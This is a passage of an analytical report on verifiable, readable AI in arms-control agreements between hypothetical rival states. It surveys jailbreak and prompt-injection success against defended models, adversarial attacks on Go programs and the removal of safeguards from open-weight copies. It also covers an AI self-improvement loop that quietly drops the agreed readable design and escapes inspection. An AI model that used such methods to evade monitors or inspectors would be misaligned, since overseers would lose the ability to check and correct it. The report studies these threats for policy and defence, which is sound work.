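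| No access to the opponent | Same program | Leela Zero | 6.1% |
| No access to the opponent | Same program | ELF OpenGo | 3.5% |
| Records of the program's games | Human Go expert | A KataGo bot on a public server | Over 90% |

The attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by leading it into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until just before the decisive capture. A commander who relied on such a system's stated confidence would get no warning.

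Keeping the weights secret did not protect KataGo. Cutting off all access protected other programs from the trained attacker, but one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from game records and used it to beat a bot that the team did not run. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several other leading programs.

KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training, and the attacker's record against one updated version fell to 0 wins in 50 games. After more training against the updated versions, the attacker won 47% of its games against a version that searched more deeply. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against new attackers with the same kind of access:

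- KataGo's developer kept adding examples of the known attack. A new attacker won 91% of games against the strongest version from the end of 2023, after training with 6% as much computation. KataGo was using 512 search steps per move, which is still superhuman.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist it. A new attacker won 81% of games at 512 steps, with less than 5% of the defender's computation, but only 4% at 4,096 steps.
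- They trained a Go program with a different network architecture. An attacker adapted to it won 78% of games, even at 65,536 steps.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a known attack, but none of their defences stopped a new attacker. The attackers always trained against a fixed copy of the opponent, and South could do the same if North declared one model and used it for years. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go also favours the defender in some ways, because the attacker can only make legal moves on a small board.

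### Language models under inside and outside access

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to help its own user with something the developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads to make it act against its user. Prompt injection is closer to what South might try against North's AI.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reportedly stopped almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the researchers' contest, which had over 500 participants, people also got past every defence they tried, even with limited information about the system.

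One result shows how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. A defence that relied on a secret check failed 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the check worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew fully. Secrecy helped a little, but the defence usually failed even with it.

Access to the weights helped attackers less than one might expect. Against one defence, an attack that used the model's internal calculations succeeded 96% of the time, and one that used only text and scores succeeded 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues consider attacks that use internal calculations still unreliable against language models. Such attacks work better on models that also process images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks with full access to these models typically achieve high success rates. A naval AI that reads camera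 and radar images might be more like these models.

As of late 2026, some attacks still need only outside access to a model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five families of text-only attacks on seven models, and one family had some success on every model. *SoK* (2025) found that outside attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on models with private weights and 36.8% of the time on models with public weights. This comparison is weak evidence of how much seeing the weights helps an attacker, because the attackers did not use them. The gap may be due to differences in how well developers had trained the models.

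The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the institute's experts have found a general-purpose jailbreak for every system they tested. Finding one took 10 minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, so developers can make attacks harder. Developers have made much less progress in protecting models with public weights. Anyone can cheaply remove these models' safeguards, and the developer cannot repair copies that other people hold. The written summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies (2025), says such models are 15 times easier to compromise, but Davies gave no figure in the talk itself.

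South could remove the safeguards from its own copy of North's model, but this wouldn't change the model on North's ships. The copy would be more useful for practicing attacks. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each has about a 7% chance of success, and at least one of 50 would succeed 97% of the time. North would probably notice 50 attempts on a system at sea. With a copy, South could make millions of attempts in private and then use only the one that worked.

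### When the reviewer is also the attacker

Kerckhoffs complained that French scholars were recommending wartime ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He blamed this partly on the lack of serious study of codebreaking. He reported that during the Russo-Turkish war, the war ministry received a coded telegram while the official in charge of its ciphers was away, and a staff officer solved it in a few hours without the key. Kerckhoffs published the weaknesses he knew of and did not think this made him a bad citizen, since France's enemies could exploit them too.

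The same argument supports showing an AI to many reviewers. Nasr and colleagues want human testers to have the details of every defence in a system. Secrecy is also a weak long-term protection for a system aboard dozens of ships, any of which an enemy might capture. North would be safer if it designed the system on the assumption that South would see it.

But KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professional players used it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the flaw until their team trained a program to look for one. Review probably works best when reviewers have powerful tools and gain something by reporting what they find. Cryptographers, for example, earn a reputation by publicly breaking ciphers. South's inspectors might have the tools, but if they found a weakness in North's AI, South would gain more by keeping quiet. North could invite reviewers from several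 countries that don't trust one another, so South could not count on the others to keep quiet too.

A repair can help an attacker find the flaw it fixes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a defender and an attacker who race to find flaws in software. Before the defender releases a repair, the attacker has to find the flaw on its own. Afterwards, the attacker can find it by studying the repair, then exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the update. If North had to declare its new weights after every repair, South could compare them with the old ones while some of North's ships were still waiting for the update.

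A proof certificate fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than any of these defences, because a proved property holds whether or not South has read the policy. But South would also have read the world model, and would look for moves the model leaves out.

A rival could also steer a fully known system without finding any flaw in it. Suppose North's AI strikes first if it puts the chance of attack above 0.3, like the first system in the earlier example, and North has published how it estimates that chance. The estimate starts at 5%, and each South warship that enters the strait multiplies the odds by 1.5. Five ships bring it to 28.6%, and a sixth to 37.5%. South could keep five ships in the strait without triggering a strike and begin a real attack from there. A third country that wanted a war could then trigger a strike by adding one decoy. Knowing the design would also help South avoid provoking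 a strike by accident, which is a good reason for rivals to exchange designs.

North could protect itself by publishing its strategy but keeping part of it random and secret. For example, it could draw the threshold at random each week from between 0.2 and 0.4. Three ships would then never provoke a strike, four would do so about 5% of the time and five about 43%, so South would have reason to stop at three. To let South check the draw later, North could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of the week's threshold combined with a long random number, then reveal both when the week ended. Few governments would want a machine to decide on a first strike partly at random, since it would sometimes attack when its own objective favoured waiting. The drawbacks of randomising patrol routes would be much smaller.

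### What each level of disclosure gives away

An attacker can do different things with different parts of a design, and the owner can change some parts much faster than others:

| What North discloses | What South gains as an attacker | How soon North could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A similar network to train and practise on | After another training run |
| Specification or objective | The limits the system will keep to, and perhaps the worst deal it would accept | Slowly, if it has to renegotiate or retrain |
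| Permission to run the system | Practice against the real system, which North can count and limit | At once, by ending access |
| Weights | Unlimited private practice and a working copy | After another training run |
| Live state | Current positions, estimates and random draws | Within hours or minutes |

The architecture alone is probably safe to disclose. In the Go experiments, changing the architecture did not remove the weakness, so hiding the architecture would not have removed it either. Disclosing the specification is riskier for a system that negotiates than for one with a single narrow prohibition, such as never causing a blackout in South.

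Some attacks require more than inspecting a system. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that outsiders can mount several serious attacks on AI agents, but that planting a lasting hidden trigger often takes inside knowledge or access. If South supplied some of the labelled examples for North's named concepts, it would gain such access, so North would have to inspect the examples.

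The weights are the hardest part to settle, because South's inspectors need them for most of their tests and North cannot replace them quickly. North could let inspectors use the weights only on its own premises, or the two sides could try building an information barrier that answers agreed questions without revealing the weights. Either arrangement would also have to limit how many questions South could ask, since the attackers in the Go experiments succeeded without seeing the weights.

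North could keep the live state secret during a crisis and release it once the positions were out of date. Kerckhoffs rejected a similar argument about ciphers, that orders in war need to stay secret for only three or four hours, because an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every other message written with the same key. Records of how North's AI judged one patrol could likewise help South predict how it would judge the next, as long as North kept the same weights.

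## Who gives up what when rivals agree to readable AI

A state that lets a rival read its AI gives up some secrecy and usually some of the AI's performance, a loss called the legibility tax. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends partly on whether the state is ahead of its rival or behind.

### A race with a 20% tax

Suppose North and South each gain one unit of AI capability a month, and North is four units ahead. South will reach North's present level in four months. Now suppose a readable design slows its builder by 20%, to 0.8 units a month.

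If both states adopt the design, North stays four units ahead, but South needs five months instead of four to cover that distance (4 ÷ 0.8), so North has each new capability to itself for a month longer. If only North adopts the design, South gains 0.2 units a month and catches up after 20 months. If both promise to adopt it but South secretly builds opaque systems for six months before North notices, South gains 1.2 units and cuts the gap to 2.8.

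Other taxes and delays give very different results:

| Tax on speed | South's time to reach North's present level if both adopt | Time until North's lead is gone if only North adopts | Gap after South cheats for 6 months | Gap after South cheats for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 months | 80 months | 3.7 units | 3.4 units |
| 20% | 5 months | 20 months | 2.8 units | 1.6 units |
| 50% | 8 months | 8 months | 1 unit | South leads by 2 |

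South's gain from cheating equals the tax multiplied by the delay, so inspectors who halved the delay would protect North as much as engineers who halved the tax.

North's lead matters too. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think an American pause might give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up. These figures only approximate the real lead, because outsiders mostly see released models and a developer may have better ones in-house. With a lead of seven units, North could adopt the design alone for 35 months before South caught up. With a lead of one unit, it would have five months, and six months of hidden cheating would put South ahead.

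A readable design might instead reduce capability once, by a fixed amount, without slowing later progress. If it reduced capability by one unit and both states adopted it, South would still be four months behind. If only North adopted it, the gap would fall to three units and stay there. If South secretly kept an opaque system, it would have the extra unit from the first day, however good the inspectors were, but would lose it when it switched the system off. If the readable design slows progress instead, a cheat gains nothing on the first day but keeps most of its later gains after returning to the agreed design.

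A design that needs more computation may delay its builder by a fixed amount of time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a leading developer's compute doubles every six months. If capability depended only on compute, a design that needed 1.6 times as much would set its builder back about four months, which is North's whole lead. Networks with nearly all their weights set to zero need at least 100 times as much by the lower estimate, which would set their builder back 40 months. But a weaker AI may also be less useful for research, so the initial delay could slow later progress.

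### Freezing a lead or leaking it

North might like an agreement that prolongs its lead, especially if South has been catching up. Suppose South gains 1.1 units a month and North gains 1. Without an agreement, South closes a four-unit gap in 40 months. If the agreement slows both by 20%, South gains 0.88 units a month and North 0.8, so closing the gap takes 50 months and South would be agreeing to stay behind for ten more months.

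North worries most about what inspectors would learn. Trailing developers already copy some of the leader's methods. In a scenario where the follower starts six months behind, Gan estimates that copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress and closes about a tenth of the gap each month. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to copy, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely.

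The same effect changes the simple model. Suppose South gains 0.6 units a month from its own research and a tenth of the gap from copying, or 0.4 units when the gap is four. If only North adopts the readable design, its lead shrinks towards two units instead of disappearing, and is still about 2.3 after 20 months. If both adopt, the tax slows South's research to 0.48 units a month but not its copying, so North's lead shrinks towards 3.2 units. If inspection doubled the rate of copying, the lead would shrink towards 1.6 units and fall below two within a year, so North would lose more than if it adopted the design alone without inspectors.

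Scher and colleagues propose limiting the scale of AI training. They expect the United States to give up its lead under these limits and say that verification could leak sensitive information, but they accept this because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency that assures one side can threaten the other's security. His own calculations include the money spent on monitoring but not this threat to security, so they probably make agreements look easier than they are.

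South would gain most from inspection. It would learn how a stronger AI works and get a better idea of what North's systems aim to do. But the weaker side may also be more tempted to cheat. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments may not behave like people in an experiment, but a South that fears being stuck in second place has a similar reason to take risks.

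### What formal models of AI races add

In the simple model, neither state chooses anything, but economists and AI researchers have also modelled how rivals decide between speed and caution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each competitor has a capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If North's capability is 0.4 higher than South's, North can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still beat a South that chose none. With a lead of only 0.1, North would have to choose a safety level below 0.1 to be sure of winning. A readable design would use up North's lead just as safety does.

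In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures spend resources on them and move more slowly than those who don't. If the procedures slowed a developer by 20%, a careless rival would be 1.25 times as fast. In that model, only the careless developer bears the risk of an accident, whereas an AI disaster might harm both rivals.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can each develop AI at up to one unit a month, but the safe speed is lower. If either firm gets ahead of the safe level, both risk losing everything. A firm that races at full speed while its rival keeps to the safe speed gains the difference between the two speeds each month until it is detected. With a safe speed of 0.8 and a six-month delay in detection, it gains the same 1.2 units.

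Fudenberg and Koh show that whether restraint can last depends on the risk as well as the delay. Suppose each extra unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by 2%, each extra unit of its rival's lowers them by 1%, and the firm discounts future profits at 2% a month. Suppose too that racing carries a constant monthly risk of disaster. Their formulas then give these results:

| Monthly risk of disaster from racing | Longest detection delay at which both can keep to the safe speed |
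|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | None: each firm prefers to race |
| 0.21% | About 4 months |
| 0.22% | About 9 months |
| 0.3% | About 56 months |
| 0.4% or more | Any delay |

On these figures, a change of one hundredth of a percentage point in the risk can matter as much as detecting violations several months sooner. North and South would therefore have to agree roughly on how dangerous opaque AI is before they could agree on how good inspections must be. Even when lasting restraint is possible, a lasting race is possible too, because a firm that expects its rival to race will also race. Fudenberg and Koh model firms but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

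*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that fear of coming second keeps rivals racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. One likely reason for the difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn somewhat more for each unit of lead, while the winner in the bleaker model gains a large advantage. Rivals who believe that a few months' lead in AI would be decisive are therefore much less likely to accept a loss of speed.

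Neither side will want to switch to a readable design first, since North loses 0.2 units for each month it switches before South. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that must decide when to stop developing for good. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, racing forever can become self-enforcing. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first. North and South could avoid some of these problems by switching on the same day, with inspectors already in place.

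Companies have the same difficulty. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The following month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the simple model, too, a state can adopt the design alone for a while without falling behind only if it has a large lead.

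### Why paying the tax does not prove good intentions

Accepting a slower design may not persuade South that North's intentions are peaceful. Patell and Guest (2026) give reasons for doubt in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. An adversary that does not believe this may start a war to stop the United States from gaining that ability.

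A sacrifice reveals good intentions only if a hostile government would be unwilling to make it. But a hostile North has even more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping South calm until North is strong enough to dominate it. If a peaceful North would accept a 20% tax to avoid a war, so would a hostile one. The same is true of a monthly tax, as long as North bears it whether or not it later attacks. The tax may still be worth accepting, but only because of what South's inspectors can read in the resulting system.

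Patell and Guest describe two further problems for promises of restraint. The first, the "power shift" problem, is that North makes the promise while it still needs other countries but may have to keep it when it no longer does. Sanctions that would hurt North today might not matter if AI had made its economy ten times larger. North might also expel South's inspectors without much fear of the consequences if it were far enough ahead.

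The "type shift" problem is that North's intentions can change, because new leaders take office or the same leaders become more ambitious as their power grows. According to Patell and Guest, a promise still reassures South only if the chance that a peaceful North turns hostile is no greater than the cost to South of a preventive war, divided by South's loss if North dominates it. If a war would cost South 20 and domination would cost it 200, South will hold back only if it puts that chance at 10% or less. At 20%, it would expect to lose 40 by trusting North and would prefer war.

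This calculation assumes that South is certain North will gain the power to dominate it. Patell and Guest think real adversaries would be much less sure, so restraint would be easier to demonstrate. If South saw only a one-in-four chance that North would ever have such power, even with a 20% chance of North turning hostile, the overall risk would be 5%, and South would wait.

Readable AI would help South more with changes of intention than with changes of power. Inspectors could notice when a new government altered a declared system's objective, which would give South some time to respond. Inspection would not stop the new government from making the change or from building an opaque system elsewhere.

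Patell and Guest also consider a deposit that North would recover if it kept its word. North could keep many of its AI chips in a third country and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if North broke the agreement. The chips would deter a hostile North only if they were worth more than North expected to gain by cheating. Chips worth $50 billion might be enough if North expected to gain $30 billion, but not if AI progress raised the expected gain to $500 billion. A very powerful North might also be able to take the chips back. Patell and Guest consider the deposit idea highly speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today.

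### How an agreement could end

Few governments would accept a slower design for ever, so the parties have to decide how the obligation ends. Finke examined earlier treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most deal instead with a state that wants to leave early. START had a 15-year term and allowed a party to withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. New START shortened the notice to three months.

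Withdrawal clauses in arms treaties have caused trouble. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. North Korea used another to leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but many remaining parties do not recognise its withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, allowed a party to leave without giving a reason, but only after about 14 years and with two years' notice.

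Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that limits the compute used to train AI. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke includes this option mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

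An agreement on readable design would need a separate rule for cheating. Suppose North discovers after six months that South has been building opaque systems, but must give four months' notice before responding. South then has ten months at full speed and gains two units, half of North's lead. North would need the right to respond at once. One proportionate response would be for North to build without the constraint for six months while South kept to it under closer inspection, which would restore the original gap. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's strategies, by contrast, any departure makes both firms race forever. That would strongly deter cheating, but a single false alarm would end the agreement.

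Long agreements are harder to sustain because the parties' computers improve while the agreement lasts. In Gan's scenario, both countries pause AI development completely, but compute keeps growing. A follower that broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, while one that broke it after two years would need less than six. He calculates that the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months, far short of five years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader would leave the leader only 4.4 months to respond, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

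Gan's figures rest on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, so the exact dates mean little. The problem should also be milder for readable AI than for a pause, because North would keep advancing while South tried to catch up. Still, if a growing stock of chips made a secret switch to opaque AI more rewarding every year, the parties would have to strengthen inspections over time.

If the agreement ended, North and South could go back to opaque designs, but South would keep whatever its inspectors had learned. South might even stay only until it had nothing more to learn from inspections. North could protect itself by disclosing its design in stages and continuing only while South complied. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can also use its last months to prepare, so South might have plans for an opaque system ready on the final day.

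### If the tax is unequal or unknown

The simple model assumes that the tax is the same for both sides and that both know what it is. If North's tax is 30% and South's is 10%, North gains 0.7 units a month and South gains 0.9. South then draws level in 20 months even though both have kept their promises, just as it would if North had adopted the design alone.

Readable designs could easily burden the two sides unequally. The burden might be greater for the most capable systems, which would hurt the leader. A design that needs extra computation would hurt whichever side has fewer chips, and the United States restricts China's access to advanced ones. The parties could compensate for a known difference by letting the more heavily burdened side use somewhat more compute.

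But they may not be able to measure the difference. Each side would have to compare its readable system with the strongest opaque one it could have made, which neither side builds under the agreement. The two sides could build both versions of a small model and compare them, although the result might not hold for large models. Each side would also have a reason to exaggerate how much it loses by making its system readable, so as to get more compensation, much as the parties in davidad's bargaining scheme had a reason to exaggerate how well they could do alone.

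The tax can also change. If South found a more efficient way to make AI readable and cut its tax to 10% while North's stayed at 20%, South would erase North's four-unit lead in 40 months without breaking any rule. The parties could agree to share such methods, though some might help the other side build stronger AI. Sharing would keep the taxes closer to equal and reduce the temptation to cheat, because at a 10% tax, six months of hidden work on opaque systems would gain South 0.6 units instead of 1.2.

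## Keeping the promise when AI systems design their successors

Rivals that share methods for making AI readable can still lose that readability if their AI systems help design the next ones. North's government might keep its peaceful intentions, so no type shift occurs, while its AI replaces the agreed design with one that neither side can read.

### How a readable design can disappear

Suppose North has declared a language model in which nearly all the weights are zero, and it tells an AI system to improve the next version. The AI system tries thousands of changes to the training program. One change stops the program from deleting weights near the end of the run, which raises the model's test scores. North's engineers accept the new model because it scores better, but South's inspectors can no longer trace the network.

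Developers already let AI systems make changes of this kind. According to the survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), models train on data they have generated and rewrite the software around them, and some have found algorithms that developers then use to build AI. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, discusses coding agents that edit their own code. Such projects usually grow a tree of modified agents and favour the branches with the best benchmark scores. If the score does not include readability, the process does nothing to preserve it. The paper also reports a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement, so inspectors could not rely on one generation's test results to judge what its descendants would be like.

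The two sides' shared concepts can also stop describing how the systems reason. In a model like Steerling-8B, each decision is a sum of contributions from named and unnamed concepts. If a successor finds a way to plan naval movements that matches no human idea, that reasoning will go through the unnamed concepts. Named concepts might supply 85% of a typical decision in one generation and 40% five generations later, even if nobody removed any from the list. The parties could name the new concepts, but they would probably need an AI to explain them.

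Human reviewers might catch all this if they had time to read what the AI systems produce.

### How much AI research AI systems already do

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The most direct measure is Anthropic's own index, in which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models made the ratings. None of the work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), which was still reporting the August figure in mid-October.

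In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each engineer's daily volume of code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average (Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). It had earlier reported a multiple of eight for the second quarter, though it may have counted code differently for the two figures. The filing also lists using AI to build later AI as a considerable safety risk.

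More code does not mean proportionally more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the eightfold figure that coding agents at least doubled a researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

METR later spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's progress, with access to staff and unreleased results. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the gain to the use of AI in research (Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*). A calculation from Anthropic's own benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR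 considered most useful, because it might help competitors. South would also be a competitor, so its inspectors could expect to see less than METR did.

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

Human code review has already become the bottleneck for Anthropic's engineers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An internal study published in October found that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week (*Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026)). These reviewers work for the builder and know its code, so an inspector from a rival state would read more slowly.

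No AI yet designs its successor entirely by itself, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's June account. OpenAI writes that it does not know how to fully reach that point safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

### An AI that demands proof from its successor

North could try to build an AI that keeps the promise itself, accepting a successor only if it can prove the successor is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents of this kind in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They called the agents "tiling" because each approves another much like itself, and the pattern repeats.

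The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, a result about any formal system T that can do basic arithmetic and can therefore express statements about its own proofs. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the standard form:

If T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X.

T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only when it can already prove X. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then X".

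1. Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. From these two facts, T proves X.
2. T can follow that reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves X".
3. The theorem assumes that T proves "if T proves X, then X". Combined with step 2, this means T proves "if T proves L, then X".
4. That sentence is L. So T proves L, and by step 1 it proves X.

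Suppose an AI that acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe is considering a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it does not know what they will be. It has to argue that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, and that the action will therefore be safe. For this, T must prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" about every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every action safe, including a blackout in South, and would be useless as a safety test. The AI therefore has to reject even an exact copy of itself.

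An AI that reasons in one proof system can approve a successor that uses a weaker one. Let T₀ be the basic system, and let each higher system add the assumption that the proofs of the system below it are correct. An AI that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, which can trust one that uses T₃. If the first AI uses T₅, the sixth uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor that reasons as it does. If North replaced its AI every six months, it would reach that point in two and a half years.

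### Partial solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this decline in proving power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes two of their constructions, in which each agent in an endless line can justify activating the next, and no agent's proving power falls below a set level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say they have only partly addressed the underlying puzzles.

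A simpler repair changes what the agent has to prove. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor imagines a program that is offered either some chocolate or the code of a possible successor. It should take the chocolate and accept only successors whose own successors will always take it too. If the program has to prove that directly, it cannot accept itself. Payor instead calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and if there is a proof, for each successor it accepts, that the successor is also good. The program can now accept itself, because it only has to prove that a proof will exist each time, not that all future proofs will be correct. Payor calls the repair brittle, and the program still rejects some harmless successors, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof exists.

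Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that common formal accounts of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski studies agents that must trust a successor without being able to predict its actions in detail. Demski reports a limited result for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements they have not had time to work out.

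These results mostly concern a successor that reasons as its maker does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the harder problem that rivals would face, in which the successor is more intelligent than its maker. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the whole approach because AI has moved from logic to statistical learning. An agent that proves something about the world still has to assume how likely its observations are, so he thinks its proofs are no more reliable than statistics. He is right about today's laboratories, which do not choose new models by proof. For an agreement, the lesson of Löb's theorem is only that an AI's own assurance about its successors cannot replace an outside check.

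### A small checker that never changes

The two governments can keep that check outside the AI by agreeing on one small proof checker, like those in davidad's plan, and letting no system run until the checker has accepted its certificate. Tegmark (2025) estimates in *Provably Safe AI* that such a program takes about 300 lines of Python, even when the proofs are complex.

The agreed specification would need a clause forbidding any system to start another AI that the checker has not passed. An AI can prove that its successor obeys this clause without proving that the checker's logic is sound, because the clause concerns only whether the check takes place. It is the governments, not the AI, who believe that a system that passes is safe, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. Weaver similarly suggests restricting which parts of its own code a self-editing machine may rewrite. Here the protected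 parts would be the checker and the code that calls it.

The checker would reject some safe successors because its fixed logic cannot prove them safe. A larger problem is that the world model cannot stay fixed. After ten generations it would have to describe technology that AI systems had invented, and AI systems would have written most of the description. The checker would still be 300 lines long, but people would have to audit a model they understood less each year.

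### A ban on successors that people cannot read

The parties could instead ban any successor that inspectors cannot read, without requiring a proof. This ban could start much sooner, since nobody can yet certify a leading model. It would have to cover the systems that design successors as well as those North deploys, because an opaque designer could hide a trigger in a readable successor.

The ban would become more expensive as AI improved. The Next Web notes that Anthropic compares its review problem to Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job leaves the slowest remaining part in control of the pace. Suppose that people's reading takes a fifth of the work of building a new system, and that AI speeds up everything else:

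| Speed-up of the other work | Time per system with reading | Time without reading | Speed lost by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 2 times | 0.60 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 5 times | 0.36 | 0.16 | 56% |
| 20 times | 0.24 | 0.04 | 83% |

At 83%, a state that secretly skipped the reading for six months would gain five months of full-speed progress, more than North's lead in the earlier example. The temptation to cheat thus becomes strong even though the rule stays the same. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause. The parties could use such a method between generations to give the inspectors time to finish.

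They could also use AI to inspect new systems, starting with one that both sides have already inspected and having each generation inspect the next. If every inspection has a 1% chance of missing a serious fault, the chance that at least one has been missed is about 18% after 20 generations and 51% after 70. A commenter on Payor's post suggested requiring the risk to shrink from one generation to the next. If it halved each time, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, the total risk would never exceed 2%. But inspections would have to become twice as reliable with each generation, even as the systems became harder to read.

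### A successor that both sides build

North and South could also build the next system together and retire their own. If each system's goal were a compact score, the parties could merge the scores, as Wei Dai suggested. In the simplest merger, the new system maximises a weighted sum of the two. Because it pursues this one combined goal, neither side has to trust the other's promises once the merger is complete.

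The merged system's choice depends heavily on the weights. Among the three power-line policies from the earlier bargain, it would choose export-first if North's weight were above 33%, reserve-first if it were below 29%, and the shared policy only in between. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists the specification of a jointly trained successor among the things AI systems might bargain over. In his model, each side can bind itself before the talks, for example by handing the negotiation to a successor with particular goals. North could build a negotiator that never accepts a weight below 50% for itself, and South one that never accepts less than 70%, and the talks would fail. The model assumes that all commitments are credible and that nobody has private information, so real talks would probably be harder.

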